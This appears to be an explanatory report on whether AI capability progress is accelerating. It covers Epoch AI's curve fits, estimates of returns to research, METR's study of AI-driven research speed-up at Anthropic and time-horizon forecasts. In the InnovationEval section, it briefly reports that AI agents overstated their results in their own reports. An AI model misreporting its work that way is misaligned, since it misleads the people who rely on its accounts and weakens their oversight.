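Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was an index of mathematical ability, built from answers to individual questions on benchmarks such as FrontierMath. The fourth was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark in which models have five attempts to submit a working program and cannot use external tools.

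Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways, in case the choice of models affected the result:

- only models that set a record on release
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- daily scores, with a straight line drawn from each record to the next

The last version prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

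Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each dataset. In the table, t is time and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data. The curves were fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon, but the last column describes the time horizon itself.

| Curve | Formula | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Exponential |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Two separate exponentials |
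| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break at the best-fitting date | Exponential, with at most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Mildly superexponential |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Superexponential, never infinite |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Superexponential, never infinite |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Double exponential, never infinite |
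| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at t₀ |

The last five curves can bend upwards but not downwards, so they cannot reveal a slowdown. The hyperbola is also an extreme case. For the ECI, it means gains above the baseline a follow the growth equation with a scale effect B of 1. For the time horizon, it is far more explosive than a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which is not among the eight. A bad score for this hyperbola would therefore not rule out a milder one.

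Epoch AI compared the curves with an expanding-window test. For the ECI, the first window covered models released up to June 2024. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each window, a period Epoch AI chose in advance. It also calculated errors for the next model alone and for periods of three, nine and 12 months.

Epoch AI checked how much the ranking depended on individual models by leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily datasets. It counted a curve among the best if that curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns. This is a rough guide to which curves perform about as well as the winner, not a formal significance test.

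Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, regardless of how it prepared the data. The reasoning split was the best curve across the three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

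WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not trained reasoning models for the benchmark's restricted conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

### What a break in 2024 implies

Epoch AI's September 2026 update estimates that the top score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. Reasoning therefore brought both a jump in scores and faster growth.

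The jump may explain why earlier analyses dated the change too early for reasoning models to have caused it. Epoch AI had found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and Ho and colleagues put their break in the same month. Ho and colleagues fitted two lines that had to meet. Such a fit cannot represent a jump, so it compensates by starting the faster line earlier. The two lines in the September update show this effect by crossing in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models.

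Progress has therefore sped up, at least in mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes it easier to train models on them, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other fields may not have sped up as much. It also notes that the term "reasoning" covers several changes made within a few months of each other. Developers trained models with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and let them use more computing power on each answer.

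The record rose at almost the same pace in both periods, by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025 and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Under a simple feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research and faster research makes AI better, the pace should have kept rising after 2024.

The timing also counts against feedback as the cause of the break. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help researchers. Popst thinks the acceleration may be temporary, because developers have been rapidly scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point. Spending on such a method can grow very fast only while it is a small part of the budget.

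A steady pace since 2024 doesn't rule out feedback. AI could be helping researchers more each year while new improvements become harder to find, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

The reasoning split also succeeded partly because of hindsight. Nobody forecasting in June 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because there weren't any. Epoch AI kept later scores out of each fit, but it chose the list of curves after the break had happened. The result is good evidence that two lines describe the past well, but weaker evidence that they will predict the future, because the next new technique could change the pace again.

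Epoch AI's findings are compatible with those of Moss, who could not tell which of four curves METR's data followed. Epoch AI mainly compared accelerating curves with a straight line, and could not choose between the accelerating curves either. It also used three other measures and included the break at reasoning models that Moss had wanted to test. Its scores tested the trend more directly than Moss's, because they measured how well each curve predicted the level of later AI models, while Moss's measured how well each curve predicted success on individual tasks.

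### Forecasts compared with later records

The scores in Epoch AI's September update allow a rough reconstruction of what several curves implied in April. The table shows four curves fitted to the 16 models that set ECI records between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. The first column of numbers gives each curve's typical error over that period, and the others give its forecasts for later dates.

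| Curve | Typical error to March 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 3.1 | 160 | 163 | 166 |
| Separate lines before and after o1-mini | 1.0 | 161 | 164 | 167 |
| Quadratic | 2.3 | 165 | 170 | 175 |
| Hyperbola | 2.5 | 165 | 171 | 176 |
| Actual record | – | 162.5 | 162.5 | 174 |

The separate lines fit the past data much better than the other curves and were also the most accurate in June. No model beat Fable 5 over the summer, so by the end of August the record was slightly below both straight-line forecasts and about eight points below the quadratic. An analyst checking then would have rejected the accelerating curves. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, close to the quadratic and seven points above the separate lines.

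The best-fitting hyperbola becomes infinite in 2030, but by the usual 95% standard the data are consistent with any date from about 2028 to about 2060. The quadratic never becomes infinite, yet its forecasts are within about a point of the hyperbola's throughout 2026. Even if Fable 5.2's score is evidence of acceleration, it provides almost no evidence about whether the curve becomes infinite.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but they call its score "just one data point". The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's September trend gives 168 for a record-setting model released on 9 November, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range.

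Part of the gap probably comes from changes in the index. Astra's score was 166 when Lee first reported it and 169 by November. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1's score rose from 164 to 166 by late October. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that every new result can shift the scores of older models because the calculation uses all the data at once. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in November, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. If these changes raised Fable 5.2's score by three points, the same as Astra's, the model would have scored about 171 on the older scale, halfway between the straight lines and the accelerating curves.

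The evidence that progress has accelerated since reasoning models arrived also depends heavily on this one score. A quadratic fitted to the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026 bends upwards by about one standard error, which is no evidence of acceleration. Adding Fable 5.2 raises the bend to about 3.5 standard errors if its score is 174, and to about 2.4 if it is 171, which is still just enough to pass a conventional significance test. These calculations treat the errors as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

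Higher scores may also overstate progress on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Rival explanations for strong releases

A similar debate took place in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and then, two months later, Claude Mythos Preview. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers four explanations for Mythos Preview's strong results:

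- **Chance or catching up.** One model barely changes the best estimate of the trend, and Anthropic had been behind on the index.
- **An unusually large training run.** Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. Anthropic could not keep increasing training compute at that rate, so the gain would have been borrowed from future models.
- **General skills for long tasks.** Models might be acquiring the general skills that the AI 2027 forecasters expected to make growth superexponential.
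- **Feedback.** AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

Todd finds the first two explanations most plausible but cannot rule out the others. He doubts the feedback explanation because he estimates that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, far too little to explain the results. One reader disputed the argument about general skills, pointing out that a junior software developer who handles projects lasting several weeks is not necessarily as good as a senior one at projects lasting years.

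Whether Mythos Preview looked ahead of trend depended on which models it was compared with. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's index, which was on trend. Another reader explained that both figures came from the same Anthropic data, but the first compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's earlier models and the second with the best models from all companies. This difference supports the idea that Anthropic was catching up.

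The explanations also lead to different predictions about later models, which should fall back towards the trend after a fluke or a single large training run but stay above it if general skills or feedback were responsible. Todd therefore proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were above trend on the index. The results were mixed, since Fable 5 was only slightly above trend in June and no model set a record in July or August.

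The November records are harder to attribute to one company catching up, because Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI lead the index together. But both companies might have greatly increased their training compute at about the same time. The index alone cannot distinguish that explanation from feedback, because it measures only the models' performance, not what went into making them.

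### How quickly an acceleration would show

In Ho and colleagues' simulations, an index could reveal a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected this delay most. Raising it from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Simulating a fourfold or eightfold acceleration instead of a doubling made surprisingly little difference to the delay.

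By this estimate, if the pace doubled in September 2026, the method could detect the change by about December. But its false-alarm rate of 38% makes any single alarm hard to trust. If one in ten such periods contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, an alarm would be correct only about 23% of the time.

A single jump in pace is also easier to detect than the continuing rise that feedback would be expected to produce. Suppose the pace started at 14 points a year in September 2024 and rose steadily, doubling in four years. With a new record about every 53 days and a typical error of one point, an analyst would need about 2.2 years of data to detect the rise reliably, and reasoning models have existed for only slightly longer than that.

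## Measuring the feedback itself

A feedback loop between AI and AI research may not be visible in past growth. While people do almost all of the research, better software hardly speeds it up, so progress can look exponential for years even if it would become superexponential once AI took over the work. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the loop directly by estimating how much software improves when research input rises and how much of the research AI already does.

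### Why a strong loop can have an exponential past

Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the research input, such as the number of researchers. With suitable units, the equation for AI research is

(dS/dt)/S = R^λ·S^(−β)

As before, λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Suppose R grows exponentially at rate g. The extra research tends to raise the growth rate of S, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas tends to lower it. The two effects balance when S grows at the rate (λ/β)·g. The first effect is stronger when S grows more slowly than this and the second is stronger when S grows faster, so growth settles at this rate from any starting point. The long-run trend is therefore exponential whatever the values of λ and β.

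The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research (r), is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

Once AI does the research using a fixed stock of computing power, R rises in proportion to S, and the scale effect B equals λ − β, as in Ord's algebra. Growth blows up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

For example, suppose software efficiency has tripled every year. Then r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6, if research input doubled every year, and ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.8, if it quadrupled. The table shows what happens after AI takes over the research, assuming that λ is 0.6 and that software efficiency is still tripling yearly when it does.

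| | Research input doubled yearly | Research input quadrupled yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth in software efficiency | 3 times a year | 3 times a year |
| Returns to research, r | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Scale effect B after the switch | 0.22 | −0.16 |
| Growth 4.1 years after the switch | Infinite | 1.9 times a year |

The two software records are identical, so fitting a curve to them could not predict which one will blow up. An analyst who also has a record of research input can calculate r, even though the software record shows no acceleration.

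### Published estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains r with a simplified model in which AI systems write research papers. The model starts with one system, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two systems.

If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. r is about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

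Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software, measuring research input by the number of researchers in a field. Forethought reports their central estimates and adds its own rough estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
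| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The vision estimate is the most relevant to modern AI, and its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, there is about a five in six chance that r is above 1 in that field. But the range doesn't allow for errors in the measure of research input. The average quality of researchers may have changed, for instance, or many of those counted may have contributed little to efficiency. The estimate is also for the efficiency of training vision systems, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently those AI researchers run.

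Forethought's figure for algorithms in general is even cruder. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while US programming employment and the number of computer science graduates each grew by about 7% a year. Forethought divides 28% by 7% to get 4.

Forethought raised its estimate of r for AI software as a whole to between 1 and 4 because it thought two effects might each double r. Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training, and new capabilities can make AI researchers more productive without making them cheaper to run. Forethought then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of hardware stops growing. That range includes both accelerating progress (r above 1) and slowing progress (r below 1).

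The pace of progress differs greatly across that range. Suppose the first software doubling after full automation takes a month. With r at 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With r at 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. Forethought expects r to fall to zero eventually, because fixed hardware must limit what software can do, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

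### Uncertain figures for software progress

An estimate of r can be no more reliable than the estimate of software progress used to calculate it. Researchers usually measure this progress by how much less training compute a model needs to match an earlier model's capability. Epoch AI collected estimates for language models. Ho and colleagues (2024) and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) both estimated a threefold improvement per year, while Scher's overall guess was 20-fold. Ho and colleagues (2025) obtained 6-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold improvements per year, depending on the method.

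The error ranges are even wider, from about 1.1 to 300 times a year across the estimates. One common method compares models of similar capability and measures how quickly their training compute falls. This can produce absurd results when there are few such models. For example, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training would become about 244 million times more efficient in a year.

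Some of the more elaborate statistical methods assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the growth rate in one such estimate by up to a factor of nine. Most of the estimates also miss much of the progress in reasoning models, because companies publish little about the compute they use after the first stage of training.

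Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The table shows what this range implies for r.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r if research input doubles yearly | r if research input quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 50 times | 5.6 | 2.8 |

Some published estimates of r rely on the figure of threefold a year. Replacing it with tenfold a year would roughly double those estimates and make a blow-up look much more likely.

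However, part of the measured progress may not come from research. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 calculations of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. A company that already had both designs could therefore record a fourfold gain in software efficiency just by training larger models.

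Extending this pattern to the largest models of recent years gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from two changes that matter more at larger scale. If such changes account for much of past software progress, then some of the gains that estimates of r attribute to researchers came from buying more chips. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations and the conclusion extrapolates from them to 10^23.

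The gains may also come from better training data. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with about 3% of its training compute. If AI could keep producing better data, it might improve software without needing ever-larger training runs. But part of these savings comes from not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

### Whether fixed computing power would stop the loop

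AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and companies have been giving them more every year. Estimating r from only the number of researchers attributes the effect of this extra compute to the researchers.

For example, suppose the number of researchers doubles every year, compute for experiments quadruples every year, and the two matter equally. Research input then grows by a factor of √(2 × 4), or about 2.8, a year. If software efficiency triples every year, r is about 1.06, but counting only researchers would give 1.6. Once AI does the research, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but leaves the stock of chips unchanged, so research input rises by a factor of only √2. The effective r is then about 0.53, well below the threshold for a blow-up.

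Forethought's main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency halves that compute, the number of experiments doubles too, and r in the example returns to 1.06. AI researchers might also learn more from each experiment by designing it better and stopping unpromising ones early. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which suggests that small experiments can replace some large ones.

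However, small experiments are not always a good guide. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations work well at small scale but not at large. Forethought also accepts that each increase in compute may have made new easy improvements available, which would run out faster if compute stopped growing. The main disagreement about software-only growth is therefore how much experiments would limit progress. Past data provide little evidence on this because compute has never stopped growing for long.

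Training time could also slow the loop, because a new AI model can take months to train. Forethought suggests that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. Ord's doubt that generation times could shrink without limit applies here, but the loop could still produce very fast growth before reaching the shortest practical training time.

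Epoch AI weighs the higher figures for software progress against the compute bottleneck and concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than it had seemed, though still possible.

### How far the loop has closed at Anthropic

Estimates of r concern what would happen if AI did the research. Outsiders need information from AI companies to find out how much of the research AI does now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

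METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing training compute, staffing data, staff surveys and the scores of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

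The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Globaia, which summarises METR's results on its website, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The pace rose 1.9-fold, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

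When METR included other companies' models, the increase fell to 1.4-fold, but this comparison is harder to interpret. The lower figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, because some of its acceleration was then catching up. It is too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Record scores on Epoch AI's index give some support to the first explanation, since they rose at a nearly constant pace from late 2024 to June 2026.

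The newest models again strongly influence the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, and reports that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Norman, Landes and Waterman, whose analysis Globaia cites, think a one-off jump still fits the data as well as a self-reinforcing loop does.

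METR's evidence on the cause is harder to check. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The most important claim, that feedback from AI was responsible, therefore rests on METR's judgment, which readers cannot fully check.

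If METR is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material. Her calculation has three steps:

- **From overall progress to software.** Progress comes from both training compute and software. If compute is growing no faster than before, software has to speed up by more than a factor of two to double the total. With training compute growing fivefold a year and software efficiency tenfold, for example, software progress would have to become 2.7 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
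- **From software to labour.** If labour and experiments matter equally and AI speeds up only the labour, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.
- **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for October 2026 is 10 times.

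Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But people can misjudge their own productivity, and a tenfold speed-up is hard to achieve. If AI did not speed up tasks that used to take a tenth of a researcher's working time, the overall speed-up could not exceed ten times, however fast the rest became.

Anthropic's measurements leave it unclear whether AI meets that requirement. The company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task. AI led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, according to Globaia, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. No part was fully automated. If these shares reflect researchers' time, a tenfold speed-up would require very large gains on the many tasks that people still led.

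### What a doubled pace says about blow-up

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration at Anthropic, growth might still be exponential. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency raises research input by φ doublings, where φ is 0 if AI gives no help and 1 if AI does all the research and experiments are not a bottleneck. If human research input also keeps growing exponentially and rφ is below 1, the research equation implies that AI's help multiplies software's long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − rφ).

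| Returns to research, r | φ at which the pace of software progress doubles | φ above which growth blows up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.26 |

If r is 1.6, the pace doubles when the loop is about a third closed, while growth is still exponential. Growth becomes superexponential when the loop is about two thirds closed, well before full automation. If r is 0.8, the pace can also double, but growth never becomes superexponential because φ would have to exceed 1. A doubled pace is consistent with both values of r, so METR's result doesn't remove the need to estimate r.

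Later data could help show whether the feedback loop is still operating. If AI gave researchers a single, lasting boost, software progress would speed up, then slow again as they used up the easier ideas. For instance, if λ is 0.6 and research input otherwise doubles every year, a boost that doubled the pace of software progress would lose half its effect on that pace in about a year. If the faster pace lasts much longer than that without extra compute or researchers, AI's help is probably still growing.

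METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it said it might have missed some. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

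### A test of whether AI can invent a method

AI can greatly speed up research without being able to do all of it. METR found that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Epoch AI tested this ability directly with InnovationEval, an evaluation described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). AI agents had to find a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper. They had not seen the paper, so they had to develop and test their own ideas. The paper's technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

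The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' reports overstated their results, so a company that relied on the agents would need people or other systems to check their work.

This result suggests that the loop is far from closed, but it covers only one technique. The agents also worked alone with a limited budget, while Anthropic's researchers choose the ideas and use AI to carry them out with far more computing power. The test therefore doesn't contradict METR's finding. But it suggests that an important part of research still depends on people, and the pace of progress on that part could limit how far φ can rise. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the technique, so their scores are weaker evidence of invention.

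### The argument from an infinite time horizon

Some forecasters expect superexponential growth for a reason that doesn't depend on r. They argue that AI will eventually succeed more than 80% of the time at any task people can do, which would make its 80% time horizon infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so they conclude that growth in the time horizon must become superexponential before then.

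The AI Futures Model, from the group behind AI 2027, depends heavily on this argument. The model relates time horizon to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Each doubling of the horizon requires d times as much progress in effective compute as the one before, where d is a parameter of the model. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, each doubling also takes d times as long. Growth is then exponential when d is 1, and the horizon becomes infinite in finite time when d is below 1.

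With the model's default settings as of early 2026, raising d from 0.92 to 1 delayed the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With assumptions chosen to produce an explosion in 2027, raising d from 0.85 to 1 delayed it from December 2027 to November 2034.

The table shows why d has such a large effect. It gives the time to reach three possible requirements for an automated coder, starting from an 80% horizon of one hour and a doubling time of four months. The calculations exclude any speed-up from AI research and use a work year of 2,000 hours.

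| Required 80% time horizon | Months if d = 1 | Months if d = 0.92 | Months if d = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44 | 30 | 22 |
| 3 years | 50 | 32 | 23 |
| 125 years | 72 | 39 | 25 |

The requirement matters a great deal when d is 1, but much less when d is 0.85. At 0.85, the horizon becomes infinite in month 27, so even a 125-year horizon arrives only three months after a one-year horizon.

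One objection is that AI systems can fail because a task is too long, not only because it is too difficult. Suppose a system has a constant chance ε of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then e^(−εt), and its 80% horizon is 0.22/ε hours. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at the same intervals, so it grows exponentially. The horizon becomes infinite only if the error rate falls to zero. Better error correction would lower the rate but would probably not eliminate every fatal mistake.

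METR's figures suggest that accumulated errors are only part of the explanation. With a constant error rate, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. It was 5.5 times as long for GPT-5 and about 14 times as long for Claude Opus 4.6. The success rate therefore falls more gradually with task length than it would with a constant error rate, which could happen if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR's longer tasks are also usually harder, so the trend combines the ability to do longer tasks with the ability to do harder ones, and the two might improve in different ways.

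The argument also doesn't establish when growth becomes superexponential or how quickly doubling times shrink. The time horizon could grow exponentially until an AI system acquired the last general skill it needed, and then jump. It could also follow a curve with d at 0.98, which would take 17 years to become infinite from a doubling time of four months. Accepting that the time horizon will eventually be infinite therefore gives no particular reason to choose 0.92.

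METR's series can't provide that reason. Halving the measured horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, changed the implied d from 0.74 to 0.92, and a break in the trend in 2024 could explain the faster growth even if d was 1 throughout. The choice of d therefore depends more on the argument about infinite horizons and on beliefs about general skills than on the data.

The model's developers have acknowledged two "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026). First, it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Second, people strongly disagreed about how superexponential the trend should be. The developers' own estimates had also changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) shortened the assumed doubling time from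 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, and Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one year.

They now prefer to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. They estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles, then extend that trend to the level expected of an automated coder. This method measures the feedback more directly and doesn't need a value for d. But it also extrapolates from a short series, and it assumes that the extra speed from AI will keep growing exponentially.

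If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of its six forecasters had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by now. METR's study then changed their forecasts more than the time-horizon trend had. All six now expect an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

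The new forecast still depends on why the pace doubled and whether it will keep rising. If the pace stays at double the old rate, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at that old rate, compared with four to five years' worth in the forecasters' model if each gain speeds up the next. Norman, Landes and Waterman also consider the possibility that one larger training run caused the jump and that AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5. In that case, they would expect superintelligence in about 2030 instead of 2027.
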